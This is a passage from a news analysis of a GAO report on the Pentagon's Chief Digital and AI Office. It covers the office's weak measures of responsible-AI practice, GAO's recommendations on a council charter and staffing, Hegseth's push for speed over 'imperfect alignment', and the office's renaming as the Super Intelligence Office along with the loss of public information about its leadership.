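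GAO also found that the CDAO was tracking finished tasks but had no measures of whether components were applying responsible AI, Bureaucracy Times reports. The CDAO could measure the share of projects that have matching requirements, or the share that monitor their systems after deployment. GAO asked about both in its survey, but for only ten projects. The CDAO could ask the same questions about all 378 projects every year, but it would still rely on officials' descriptions of their own work unless someone checked a sample.

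The CDAO may also rewrite or drop some of the plan's remaining tasks, because Hegseth's strategy directed it to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with the strategy's directives. Dropping unfinished tasks would raise the percentage finished without any new work.

### What GAO recommended

GAO recommended to the Secretary of Defense that the CDAO issue a charter defining the council's roles, responsibilities and meeting frequency, and that it address the Responsible AI Division's workforce needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email.

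The charter recommendation is the easier one to carry out, because a few officials could write a charter in weeks. The staffing recommendation is more open to interpretation, since "address" could mean hiring seven people, borrowing staff from another office or deciding that the division needs fewer than ten. The department's agreement is hard to reconcile with the CDAO's forecast that it would probably not fill the posts, unless the department borrows staff, decides that the division needs fewer people or finishes the restructuring first.

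GAO also suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out earlier recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026. The workforce recommendations probably come from a December 2023 report, in which GAO found that the department could not fully identify who belonged to its AI workforce or which positions needed AI skills. GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for the remaining steps, set a timeline for them and update its personnel plan, and the department partially agreed.

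The two staffing problems are related, because a department that doesn't know which of its employees have AI skills will find it harder to lend the Responsible AI Division a suitable engineer. If recommendations from 2023 were still open more than two years later, the department's agreement in 2026 is weak evidence that it will act soon. Congress can make the recommendations binding by writing them into law.

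Hegseth's view of bureaucracy is another obstacle to the recommendations. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, he said it was unacceptable for staffing and committee cycles to take months and years. He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. A council that had to review every project before it could proceed might well cause the delays he objects to.

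But the working council is for sharing solutions, and GAO did not propose letting it veto projects. The Air Force's experience suggests that a lack of meetings can slow people down too. The 2022 plan presents responsible AI as a way to speed up adoption, on the theory that troops hesitate to use systems they don't trust. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Oliverio that responsible AI should be considered "the same as operationally effective AI". He pointed to testing, which helps operators understand a system's strengths and weaknesses.

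Hegseth's argument is a poor reason to skip testing recognition software in snow. If the software fails there, troops will stop using it or, worse, keep using it, and the developers will have to fix it anyway. The argument is better suited to paperwork that has no effect on the system.

### A new name and a shorter list of leaders

A GAO representative told NPR that the Pentagon had not carried out either recommendation by October 22, but the report had come out only eight days earlier. The Pentagon did not respond when NPR asked when it planned to act, and GAO set no completion date. GAO lists both recommendations as open and will update their status once it has confirmed what the Pentagon has done.

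On November 13 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). The change followed President Trump's September order that federal agencies call AI "super intelligence". Existing programs, requests to industry and partnerships were to continue without interruption.

Cameron Stanley, who heads the office, said in the announcement, "We have moved beyond experimental prototypes." That may be true of Maven, which has thousands of users, but Czyz had said a few weeks earlier that some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The announcement describes the office's job as getting tools to troops "at speed and scale". Newsroom America's account of the announcement does not mention responsible AI, the working council or the vacant posts.

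The renaming does not change existing law on AI, and by itself is no reason to think oversight has weakened. The loss of public information is a more concrete problem. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reported that the office's redesigned website listed only two leaders, Stanley and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, while earlier versions had named others. Pentagon spokespersons declined to confirm who directed the Maven Smart System and gave no updated information about the office's structure.

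An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Col. Molly Solsbury was no longer Maven's program director and that several other senior roles were unfilled. The Pentagon did not confirm either point. Savan Kong, a former DOD official who now runs an AI company, said that reorganizing is normal but that it matters who runs a program like Maven.

The missing names probably matter more to Congress, companies and the public than to a Marine Corps developer, who can look for a contact through internal channels. They now have a harder time finding out, for example, whether the office still has a senior official for responsible AI. The department could settle that by publishing an organization chart, as it did for the CDAO in February 2025, and the council's charter once one exists.
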